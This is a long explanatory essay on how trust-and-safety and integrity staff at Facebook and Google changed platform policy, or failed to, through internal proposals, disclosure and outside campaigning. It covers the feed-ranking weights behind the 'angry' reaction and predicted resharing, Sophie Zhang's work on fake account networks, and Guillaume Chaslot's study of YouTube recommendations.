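# When trust-and-safety staff have changed platform policy: from inside, by disclosure and after leaving

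## Who safety staff are and how to tell whether they changed anything

Trust and safety is the technology industry's term for writing and enforcing rules against abuse and harm on an online service. Facebook called much of the same work "integrity". AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to do similar work. These staff often see a product's harms before anyone outside the company does, but they rarely make the final decision about how to respond. Some have argued for changes inside the company, some have taken documents to reporters, regulators or legislators, and some have quit and campaigned. When have these efforts changed what a company did or what the law required?

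Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, traces the name "trust and safety" back to at least 1999 and lists eBay among its early users. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors in the field, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) now estimates that more than 100,000 people do this work worldwide. Most of them are not content moderators, according to Shulruff and Menking's *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026). "Safety staff" is necessarily a loose label, because product managers, engineers and researchers without a trust-and-safety title do some of the same work, and some of the best-known dissenters were among them.

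### What the teams do and what they answer for

TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* gives the usual division of labour. Content policy staff write the rules. Operations staff run daily moderation, often through outside vendors, and engineers build the software that detects violations. Data scientists estimate how much rule-breaking remains on the service, and investigators trace the networks behind it. TSPA also lists lawyers, product managers and public policy staff (who manage relations with governments), so job titles don't distinguish trust and safety staff from other departments, and it is easier to go by what each group is responsible for.

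Product teams are responsible for launches. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, evaluates them partly on how quickly they ship. Lawyers are responsible for legal exposure, and public policy staff for the company's standing with governments. A harm that is legal and doesn't upset a government may therefore concern none of these groups, which leaves trust and safety as the only team with a professional reason to raise it.

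Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, says in his Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work* (2026) that many executives see trust and safety as a "cost center" because the work disables ads, blocks accounts, slows development and reduces engagement (clicks, comments, shares and time spent). The 47 professionals whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed often said that colleagues treated them as naysayers or blockers. They also described having heavy responsibility but limited autonomy. Researchers disagree about whose interests these staff serve. Shulruff and Menking found that protecting users was by far the most common motive, whereas Denyer Willis, in an earlier interview study that they cite, concluded that these professionals mainly protect their companies.

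### One ranking change, from finding to launch

Ranking is the automated ordering of posts that decides what each user sees first. A departing Facebook employee gave a simplified formula for it in December 2020, in a note that survives alongside Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo by the same person:

V = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

V is the score that decides how high a post appears. "Upstream" is the engagement the system predicts from the person about to see the post. "Downstream" is the engagement it predicts from other people if that person passes the post on. The weight γ₁ scales the whole score, and Facebook's ordinary demotions of harmful posts change only γ₁. The weight γ₂ sets how much the downstream part counts. A safety team that wanted to stop rewarding posts for their likely spread would, roughly, set γ₂ to zero.

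The idea for a policy change starts with a research finding. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, mostly from large platforms. Several had seen that heavily reshared posts tended to be low quality, especially posts with long share chains or high predicted downstream engagement. A proposal can be stopped at this stage without a formal rejection, for example when a manager assigns the researcher to other work. One researcher told Blackwell about "pushback from Legal on research or projects", and a former Facebook product manager said that performance reviews rewarded flashy new features over the grind of basic moderation work.

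The next step is an experiment, and Facebook staff planned one for almost exactly this change in *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document. They had already dropped the downstream-share prediction for posts about civic matters and health, and wanted to test dropping it for all posts, alongside two other limits on resharing. The month-long test would cover 4 percent of users in most of the countries that Facebook rated most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. The three limits would be tested on 3 percent of users, and the other 1 percent would be a control group. Staff would track inflammatory content, misinformation and growth measures such as the number of sessions.

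Whoever decides how long a test runs and which metrics count has a good deal of power over the result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 26 experts, including staff of 15 platforms, puts the typical experiment at between three days and three months. This is long enough for most product changes. In a review of 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. Changes to content quality are one exception. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking. After a month these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5 percent three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but had more than recovered by the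 third month. A safety team whose change looks bad in week three may well be right to ask for more time, though a product manager who refuses has an ordinary business reason.

Other departments then review the launch. In the Facebook memo, the departing employee wrote that the public policy team helped review significant changes to the news feed, and that it and the communications team often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. The memo also quotes colleagues who objected that one organisation both wrote the rules and kept governments happy. A commenter noted that Twitter had separate reporting lines for these two jobs. Meta has since replied that public policy is one of many teams it consults and that no single team determines a moderation decision. That reply is about content decisions and doesn't address how often the public policy team's objections blocked a ranking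 change.

Some objections at this stage are technical rather than political. The employee who wrote the memo also opposed penalising downstream engagement, arguing that Facebook could remove more bad content by other means for the same loss of engagement. Someone who knows only that Facebook rejected a safety proposal can't tell whether it did so for political or technical reasons.

A senior product manager decides whether to launch a change, or top executives do if the change is large. Sigerson and colleagues describe experiment results as one of several inputs to that decision. A former TikTok process manager told Blackwell that it is "super hard for engineering or policy to convince CEOs of anything" from the bottom up. A launched change may also be undone later. The departing Facebook employee believed that the company still counted downstream engagement in full when it judged later experiments.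 If so, any engineer who found another signal that favoured the same posts would see good results and could bring those posts back without changing γ₂.

Safety staff also review launches that other teams propose, which DTSP, an industry body, counts as part of trust-and-safety work. At Meta, risk assessors once had to approve an update before it reached users. Allyn and Bond reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments and let product teams decide whether to ask for a human review. That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in the risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Meta says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that AI does not replace human judgment and frees experts for novel and high-impact cases.

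The reviewers got part of their power from outside regulators, so an employee who stops a launch "from inside" may be using a veto that a regulator created. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to run privacy reviews. Internal documents suggest that European users will be somewhat insulated from the new system because the Irish headquarters will still make decisions about them.

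### Three routes

Working inside means seeking change as an employee, for example by doing research, writing a proposal, escalating to an executive or signing an internal protest. Disclosure means current or former staff giving internal documents or first-hand testimony to the press, regulators, legislators or courts. Influence after leaving covers what former staff achieve without relying on inside material, such as through outside research, campaigning or advice to legislators.

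Many careers include all three routes. Someone may propose a fix, lose the argument, resign, hand over files and then spend years lobbying for a bill. Assigning that person to one route would force a choice the facts don't support, so it makes more sense to sort acts. If the company adopts the proposed fix before anyone outside knows of it, the credit goes to inside work. If a legislator drafts a clause around the leaked files, the credit goes to disclosure, even though the leaker has long since left. An internal petition that reaches the newspapers is a mixed case, because the petition is inside work and the leak is disclosure. The timing of management's response may show which mattered.

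### What counts as a change

Four kinds of outcome count as a change of policy, and they differ mostly in who can undo them. A hearing, an apology or a week of bad headlines can lead to a policy change but doesn't count as one.

| Outcome | Who makes it | Who can undo it | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal practice (a ranking weight, a review step, staffing) | Managers and executives | The same people, without notice | Usually nothing, short of a leak or a lawsuit |
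| Published rule | The company's policy staff and executives | The company, in public | The wording and date, much less the enforcement |
| Court order, including a consent judgment (a settlement that a court enters and can enforce) | A judge, often on terms the parties negotiated | A court, or the order's own end date | The terms, and sometimes reports on compliance |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | The text and the record of enforcement |

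Binding agreements with a regulator, such as Meta's with the FTC, belong with court orders, since an outside body can enforce them.

Facebook (2018) described a forum that met every two weeks to discuss possible changes to its published rules, attended by specialists in law, operations, public policy, communications and product, among others. It said that it published the changes every month, which makes the date of a rule change easier to establish than that of any other outcome. But rule changes are easy to overrate, because moderators work from detailed instructions that may differ from the rule's intent. One participant in Blackwell's workshops called this "the gap between policy and protocol".

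Laws are hard to undo, but they can have little effect inside a company. Citron and Waldman argue that trust and safety is turning from a broad effort to keep online spaces healthy into compliance, with paperwork replacing collaboration. Changing a weight in a ranking formula might help users more than a law that mainly produces reports, even if no outsider ever reads about the change.

### Tests for giving credit

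Suppose an employee complained and the company later changed. Six questions help to decide how much the complaint had to do with it.

1. What did the employee ask for? A dated proposal is much better evidence than a recollection from years later, when everyone knows how the story ended.
2. What changed? Companies often grant something narrower. An employee who asks for γ₂ to go to zero everywhere, and gets it only for civic and health posts, has won part of the request.
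3. How soon? A company can alter a ranking weight in a day, while a statute usually takes years. A two-year gap is therefore awkward for a claim about ranking and normal for a claim about a law. A very short gap can mislead as well, if the company had the change ready before the employee spoke.
4. What evidence links the two? The best is a decision-maker or a document from the time that gives the employee's work as the reason.
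5. What else was pushing the same way? Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the media and the company's own ethical reasons as motives for caring about quality, quite apart from keeping users.
6. Did it last? In January 2025 Meta replaced its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users, which shows how fast a company can drop even a large and public safety measure.

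The evidence in each case supports one of three verdicts. Attribution is direct if a decision-maker or document credits the employee. It is contributory if evidence shows that the employee's work influenced the decision alongside other pressures. Otherwise, the evidence shows only that the change came after the employee acted. Statements from the people involved should always be discounted somewhat, because an executive would rather not admit to yielding to a leak, and a former employee would like their years of effort to have mattered.

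### Why quiet success is hard to see

Public documents lean towards cases where a company refused what its safety staff asked for, if only because refusals are more likely to be disclosed. When staff succeed internally, a feature launches in a slightly different form or a harmful one never launches, and nobody outside learns that there was an argument. When they fail, somebody may be angry enough to leak the memo, or a plaintiff's lawyers may obtain it.

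The effects of safety work are also hard to measure. A participant in Blackwell's workshops said it is easier to report total takedowns than problems that early action prevented. Another said that people notice bad moderation at once, while the damage from doing too little builds up slowly and is hard to quantify.

Sixteen of Blackwell's 33 participants agreed to be named, and only one of them worked for a major technology company at the time. Of the 17 who stayed anonymous, 11 were current full-time employees of such companies. Non-disclosure agreements are part of the reason current employees stay anonymous. Named public accounts therefore come mostly from people who have left, who may well have had worse experiences than those who stayed. Shulruff and Menking, who gave their interviewees pseudonyms and spoke mostly to people still in the industry, heard plenty of frustration, but also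 heard from staff who had seen their work reduce harm. Broader interview and survey studies of employees who speak up correct for some of this bias, though they too depend on who agrees to answer.

Inside work may succeed more often than it seems to, but disclosure also has failures that the public never sees, such as a tip that a regulator filed away or documents that no editor found interesting. The well-known whistleblowers are the ones who got attention, so a tally of famous successes by route would mostly measure publicity. It is more informative to follow a single demand through one company and compare what it achieved as an internal proposal with what it achieved once outsiders had the documents.

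## Facebook's integrity teams, 2016–2021: changes made and refused from inside

Proposals are easiest to follow this way at Facebook, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of its internal documents in 2021, including research notes, launch announcements and arguments among staff about the news feed. Facebook called them a "curated selection", according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. A former integrity worker argued in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that the company's "posting culture" makes the documents easy to misread. Launch notes and records of meetings with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, are much better evidence of what the company decided than posts on an internal message board, which show what one employee thought.

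### A points system for the news feed

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company feared that they might eventually leave. It responded with a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points each time one user responded to another. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little over a month to decide how many points each kind of response would earn. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and combined the answers with data from experiments. Mosseri, who then ran the news feed, announced the change to the public in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) as a way to favour posts that start conversations.

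These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the same figures except for event replies. A comment counted as significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook could then adjust the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

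In this invented example, interactions between friends count in full. A photo of a dog gets 60 likes, 2 "love" reactions and 1 significant comment, for a score of 60 + 10 + 30 = 100. A news story about a local crime gets 10 likes, 20 "angry" reactions, 4 plain reshares and 6 significant comments from people arguing, for a score of 10 + 100 + 20 + 180 = 310. The story scores about three times as high as the photo, despite having 40 interactions to the photo's 63. If everyone who responded to the story was a stranger to the person who posted it, its score falls to 93, below the photo's. Real ranking was more complicated because the software used predicted interactions and thousands of other signals.

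Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* correctly objected to press coverage that singled out the "angry" reaction, since all five emojis carried the same weight. This matters for judging the later fix. Nobody at Facebook had set out to reward anger. Posts that started arguments did well because they drew comments, and in the example the comments contribute more points than the angry reactions.

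The ranking change did much of what Facebook wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the service each day. But by November 2018 an internal researcher had found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. In April 2019 two researchers reported complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80 percent because of the new ranking. Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for what they posted, but the click data didn't depend on their accounts.

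### Three years to zero

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to trace how much weight Facebook's ranking gave the "angry" reaction. Early on, a staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four, so anger still counted as much as love.

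In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and anti-vaccine posts. That July a proposal began to circulate to count each of several emoji reactions as one like, or as nothing. An employee described it as an easy fix that raised "fewer policy concerns" than building software to recognise toxic comments, but it required senior people to accept that some emotions should count for more than others. Two employees made reasonable objections, one calling anger a "core human emotion" and the other pointing out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute because, as a staff member later wrote, "the voice of caution won out". Staff later raised the idea again, and someone proposed removing the angry button, but the weights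 did not change.

In 2020 Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5, which avoided ranking one emotion above another. Meanwhile, new research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This gave the company a nonpolitical reason to single out anger. In a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for anger would be more "externally defendable". They settled on zero, and Facebook adopted it that September.

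Users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Neither press account gives the size of these effects. In the same overhaul, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments and raised the weight of "love", so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. It is plausible that activity didn't fall, because users clicked "angry" far less often than other reactions. According to a 2020 document, they clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like".

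A Facebook spokesperson told Merrill and Oremus that the company keeps working to understand what creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Another told Metz that it continually refines the formula based on research and user feedback. Both statements are consistent with the documents but omit the refusals in 2019. The change can be attributed directly to staff, who proposed a number and gave their evidence. The company adopted that number about 14 months later, a year before the public knew of the argument. It was a fairly small win, since with anger at zero and "love" at two, the crime story in the example would still score 210 points to the dog's 94.

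### Predicted resharing

The more important target was the downstream part of the score, the engagement predicted from people further along the chain of reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Colleagues later concentrated on the downstream prediction. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed the prediction for those categories in spring 2020. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal launch note for the change.

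Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg that April on the idea of a wider change. According to her memo about the briefing, he didn't think "we could go broad". He was willing to test the change, but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Brian Boland, a former executive who quit in 2020 over the platform's effect on polarisation, told CBS News that the memo was a perfect example of growth conflicting with safety.

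Zuckerberg's condition was hard to meet. MSI counted comments and reshares, and the proposal was meant to stop Facebook from promoting posts because it expected people to comment on or reshare them. If the proposal worked, it would probably lower MSI, the number Zuckerberg meant to judge it by. A safety team could pass this test only if users made up for the lost interactions elsewhere in the feed.

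In their plan for the month-long ranking test, Facebook staff wrote that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The test therefore extended the change beyond civic and health posts to every kind of post. Staff also thought a rule that ignored a post's subject would be easier to defend, since nobody would have to judge individual posts. They had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content fall.

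In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook's own staff had given the company much the same advice 16 months earlier. User surveys and heavy criticism over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 came between that advice and the announcement, so the integrity team's work was at most a contributing cause.

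A safety measure could also win approval and then do very little. A demotion might cut a post's ranking score by half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with that score would still be at the top of anyone's feed after the cut, and one employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

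### Common Ground and the public policy team

Staff were already losing arguments about divisive content before the new formula. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher and sociologist. Lee had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. According to her presentation, 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendations.

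In 2017 Facebook set up a task force called Common Ground and new integrity teams around the company. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed the work. The task force decided early on to deal only with the vilification of opponents, and not to try to change anyone's beliefs or stop people from arguing. One proposal would have let the moderators of a parenting group move a fight about vaccines into a temporary subgroup. Another would have recommended a wider range of groups to users. The project would also have changed how the news feed ranked posts, according to Engadget's *Facebook axed political discussion feature over fear of bias allegations* (2018). Task force members warned that some of their ideas were "antigrowth" and would require the company to "take a moral stance".

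Facebook shelved Common Ground in late summer 2018. Seetharaman (2018), in *Facebook’s lonely conservative takes on a power position*, reports that one reason was fear of accusations of bias against conservatives. The article says the objections came from Joel Kaplan, the company's head of public policy and a former deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. People who heard him at the time told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he called the efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic".

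He had some reason to worry about the politics. Integrity staff had found that the network of accounts and publishers on the American far right was larger than that on the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait headlines reduced conservative material more. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the news feed's integrity team, agreed that this was true in the United States but said the effect was reversed in other countries. He thought executives paid too much attention to American politics.

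Uribe's proposal, "Sparing Sharing", is the clearest case of a partial win. His team wanted to reduce the spread of posts that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had far more influence on the ranking than someone who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were unusually partisan. Some were active up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Kaplan and other executives objected that the change would be unfair to ordinary enthusiasts, and people in the discussions remember him giving the example of Girl Scouts promoting their cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings. After hearing both sides in a short meeting, Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80 percent. He also asked the staff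 not to bring him anything like it again, according to people briefed on the meeting. Uribe left the company within the year.

By then every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as from engineering managers. Employees called this review "Eat Your Veggies". It ended an attempt to classify extremely polarised content and another to act more strongly against political clickbait than against other clickbait. Staff did get Facebook to penalise publishers that repeatedly shared false news, and to give some promotion to stories that appealed to a broad range of readers.

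Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the review, said it answered reasonable concerns that engineers might let their own politics shape the platform. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president for integrity, instead wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) that it responded to criticism that technology companies had failed to foresee misuse of their products. He also accused the newspaper of building its story on "a couple of isolated initiatives" and ignoring dozens of changes that the research had informed, including limits on which groups Facebook recommended. Kaplan said that he and other executives had approved some of the proposals, and that he had been trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the rest.

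Rosen's point about groups is fair, since it suggests that Facebook eventually acted on the kind of problem Lee had described. But the policy team could still veto changes. According to the internal memo on political influence at Facebook, reviewers blocked another set of changes to group recommendations in July 2020, two months after Rosen's reply. They said they did so because the affected political pages might accuse the company of "shadow-banning", or secretly hiding their posts, during an election.

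### Emergency measures in 2020

For the 2020 presidential election, Facebook switched on stronger measures against hateful and deceptive content. They were temporary, so nobody had to accept a permanent drop in engagement. At first they seemed to have worked. "It was like we could take a victory lap," a former employee said in one of the reports that Nieman Lab collected. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* (2021) recounts that Facebook lifted measures after the vote, while supporters of Donald Trump were organising against the result.

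"Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed the election had been stolen, grew quickly in the following weeks. Facebook's researchers later called the company's enforcement against them "piecemeal" and wrote that it had little policy on "coordinated authentic harm", meaning damage done by real people acting together under their own names. Rules against fake accounts didn't cover this.

After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook brought in its "Break the Glass" emergency measures, some of which it had earlier undone. One measure capped the weight given to live videos at 60 times. Facebook had previously given them a weight of up to 600 times to encourage live broadcasts, which had helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook did not reply when Merrill and Oremus asked about these weights. More generally, it said it had eased the election measures in response to conditions on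 the platform and information from law enforcement. Haugen alleged in a complaint to the US securities regulator that the company had misled investors about its role in the events around the election and the attack, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

Engineers could evidently restore a limit within days once executives wanted it, so technical difficulty can't explain why it had been off. The staff who designed these tools deserve direct credit for creating them, but executives decided to use them again in January, when they faced a riot.

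Facebook also broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on elections, after the 2020 vote. The company said it had merged the work into a larger integrity organisation so that more products would benefit. Some staff saw it as a retreat. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, writes that the break-up and the Capitol attack increased Haugen's concern that Facebook was doing too little about misinformation. Earlier in 2020, an employee wrote about colleagues who felt angry and powerless after Facebook left up Trump's posts about protesters in Minneapolis. The employee still advised anyone who wanted to fix Facebook to "do it within" (Fortune, 2021).

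### Sophie Zhang and the fake networks

Sophie Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 as a data scientist on the team that dealt with fake engagement, which was mostly commercial spam. In her spare time she began looking for political manipulation, which was technically within the team's area, though nobody expected her to do it. She described what happened when she found some in her testimony to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (*Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

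In Honduras, thousands of fake accounts were promoting the president, Juan Orlando Hernández. After Zhang reported them, Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half months to take the network down. Zhang briefed Rosen personally. By her account, everybody agreed the situation was terrible, but they couldn't agree on what to do or how much priority it deserved. The network came back immediately after the removal.

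Zhang guessed that the delay was mainly due to a lack of staff time, and possibly also to politics, because a president was involved. Lost engagement is a poor explanation. She told the committee that a few thousand accounts were a minuscule part of a service with two or three billion users, and she doubted that anyone had even thought about the loss. She had also noticed that fake accounts with no direct tie to a politician were often easier to remove, which gave political leaders a perverse reason to run their fake accounts openly.

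Attention in rich countries affected priorities very differently. Before the British election of 2019, accounts were posting suspiciously similar praise for Boris Johnson, and colleagues asked Zhang about six times to investigate urgently. The accounts belonged to real people who thought it would be funny to pretend to be bots.

The network in Azerbaijan harassed the opposition and independent journalists. It used thousands of Facebook Pages, the profiles meant for businesses, organisations and public figures, to post comments as if each Page were a different person. Zhang used to warn colleagues that somebody would eventually notice, and that it would look awful if Facebook had failed to act on the problem for a year. Facebook removed a network there only after she had left. In April 2021 the Guardian examined the top 300 comments on one post by an independent Azerbaijani outlet and found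 that 294 came from inauthentic Pages. Azerbaijan Internet Watch's *Facebook looks the other way when it comes to Azerbaijan and others* adds that all the Pages that had swarmed another outlet, Meydan TV, were still active.

For most of this time nobody refused Zhang's requests outright. She suspected people didn't want an official answer on record that would make them look bad. Around the start of 2020 her managers told her to stop the civic work and keep to her assigned tasks, or lose her job. Facebook later fired her over her performance, according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021). The company disputed her description of its priorities and pointed to the many manipulation networks it had removed elsewhere.

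Zhang's farewell memo reached the press, and the Guardian's series and her testimony followed in 2021. These gave the cases far more attention than they had received inside Facebook. They may have contributed to the action in Azerbaijan, but the state of the comments there in 2021 suggests that any improvement was partial. Zhang didn't expect British legislation to help much, at least for these countries, since neither country's government was likely to make Facebook remove a network that served its own interests. More broadly, she proposed separating rule-writing from government relations, as other Facebook staff had. She also proposed that Ofcom, the British regulator, test companies by posting banned material under controlled conditions and counting how much they caught.

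The removal in Honduras nevertheless resulted directly from work inside the company. Zhang says she was acting without any outside report, so it's hard to see who else would have started the process. But she couldn't get anyone to keep the network off the site.

### Why some proposals got through

| Proposal | Result | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the influence of hyperactive users (2017) | Approved at a fifth of the proposed weight | Effect on partisan publishers |
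| Common Ground (2018) | Shelved | Fear of bias claims; expected cost to growth |
| Different weights for different emotions (2019) | Refused | Reluctance to judge emotions |
| Weight of zero for "angry" (2020) | Adopted | None left by September 2020 |
| Remove predicted resharing for civic and health posts (2020) | Adopted | None on record |
| Remove it for all posts (2020) | Refused, with exceptions for a few countries | Possible loss of MSI |
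| Remove the Honduran network (2018–2019) | Done after 11.5 months, then undone by its operators | Low priority; a president's involvement |

Facebook's leaders weighed the loss of engagement when deciding on changes, though less consistently than critics such as Boland suggest. When Zuckerberg announced the 2018 formula, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He accepted that because he believed in the change and thought it would help the business in the long run. Integrity staff usually had to show that their proposals wouldn't reduce engagement. The "angry" change met that standard, but the wider limit on resharing probably couldn't.

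Political exposure better explains the refusals of 2017 and 2018, and staff seem to have learned from them. By 2020 they were proposing rules that applied regardless of a post's subject, and asking the communications department which number would be easier to defend. This probably got more measures approved, but it also meant that staff chose proposals partly by how they would sound if they became public, rather than only by how much harm they would prevent.

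The timing of these decisions is hard to separate from politics. Eli Pariser, an activist who had discussed polarisation with Facebook officials, said the company went through a period of sincere soul-searching after the 2016 election. He thought this began to end in March 2018, with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained the data of tens of millions of users. Common Ground's proposals were ready that summer. In September managers told the news feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". By contrast, Facebook made the civic and health change in the first months of the pandemic, when false health claims were an obvious danger.

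Cox was one of Zuckerberg's top deputies, but he still lost most of his fights over integrity ranking and Common Ground. His departure in 2019 hurt mainly because it left the remaining staff with nobody senior to argue for them. Disputes that the departments couldn't settle went to Zuckerberg, who set the terms for both Sparing Sharing and the resharing change. An employee could have the evidence, the engineering and a powerful ally, and still need to persuade him. Sean McKessy, who once ran the US securities regulator's whistleblower office and now represents whistleblowers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that Facebook was "not a typical public company with checks and balances".

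Outsiders had a form of pressure that employees lacked. Zhang told the committee about a group that had reported a problem in its country without success. When the group threatened to tell the New York Times that Facebook didn't think the country was important, the problem quickly became a priority.

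## Former Google employees and the changes of 2018–2019

Guillaume Chaslot and Tristan Harris changed little as employees of Google, which owns YouTube, and set out to create outside pressure after they left. Chaslot was an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations and Harris was a designer, so neither was trust-and-safety staff by title. After leaving, Chaslot collected data that any outsider with the right software could have collected, while Harris gave talks and interviews and built a campaign. Chaslot later advised Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, according to WBUR (2019).

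### How Chaslot sampled recommendations

Chaslot worked at YouTube in 2011 and then at Google, according to MIT Technology Review (2018). The engineers around him were trying to increase the time people spent watching. He and a few colleagues used their own time to propose ways to show people more varied videos, but he says his managers adopted none of them. Google fired him in 2013, officially over his performance, but he says it was because he had pushed for these changes.

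In the summer of 2016 he wrote a program that imitated a viewer with no history on the site. He published its results on a website called AlgoTransparency. The program worked in four steps:

1. It searched YouTube for a phrase, such as "is the earth flat or round", and picked a starting video from the results.
2. It recorded the videos that YouTube recommended "up next". Because the program had no viewing history, these were YouTube's general recommendations and not personal ones.
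3. It opened the recommended videos and recorded what YouTube recommended beside those, through several layers.
4. It repeated this thousands of times and counted how often each video came up.

If the program followed five recommendations from each video through three layers, it would record 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 recommendations from one starting point. A video that appeared 31 times would make up 20 percent of them, whether or not any person had watched it.

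Chaslot found that recommendations for phrases such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming" led towards conspiracy theories and anti-science videos. More than 80 percent of the recommended videos about the pope described him as "evil", "satanic" or "the anti-Christ". His best-known data came from the 2016 presidential election. On 12 dates between August and November, the program ran equal numbers of searches for "Trump" and "Clinton" and collected more than 8,000 recommended videos. Two journalists later sorted 1,000 of the most recommended videos. Just over a third were neutral or irrelevant. Of the other 643, 551 favoured Trump and 92 Clinton.

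YouTube said it strongly disagreed with the method, data and conclusions, and that its recommendations reflected what people searched for, how many videos were available and which ones people chose to watch. The point about availability is a good one, because nobody knew what share of all election videos favoured Trump. The ratio therefore can't show whether the software favoured pro-Trump videos or there were just more of them to recommend. The reporter who wrote up the data also warned that the sample might not be perfectly representative. The point about choice is weaker, because what people choose depends partly on what YouTube offers them.

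YouTube had the records to settle the argument about its recommendations. According to The Next Web (2019), Chaslot asked it to publish which videos it was recommending, but it had not done so by June 2019. One channel owner showed journalists his private traffic figures. Recommendations were the largest source of views for all but one of the videos whose figures he shared. This confirms that recommendations could make a video popular, but not that YouTube favoured one side.

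### Proposals that YouTube turned down

While Chaslot was collecting data, people inside Google were asking for more specific policy changes. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left the company in 2016, had suggested a third category between allowed and banned videos. YouTube would keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. He argued that bad actors quickly learn a rule's limits and stay just inside them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy and was refused, according to the Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation based on conversations with more than twenty current and recent employees.

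Another employee wanted to flag videos that fell just short of breaking the hate speech rules and stop recommending them. A third grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. In February 2018, a video claiming that survivors of the Parkland school shooting were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, and management rejected that too. The person who described this rejection didn't know the reason.

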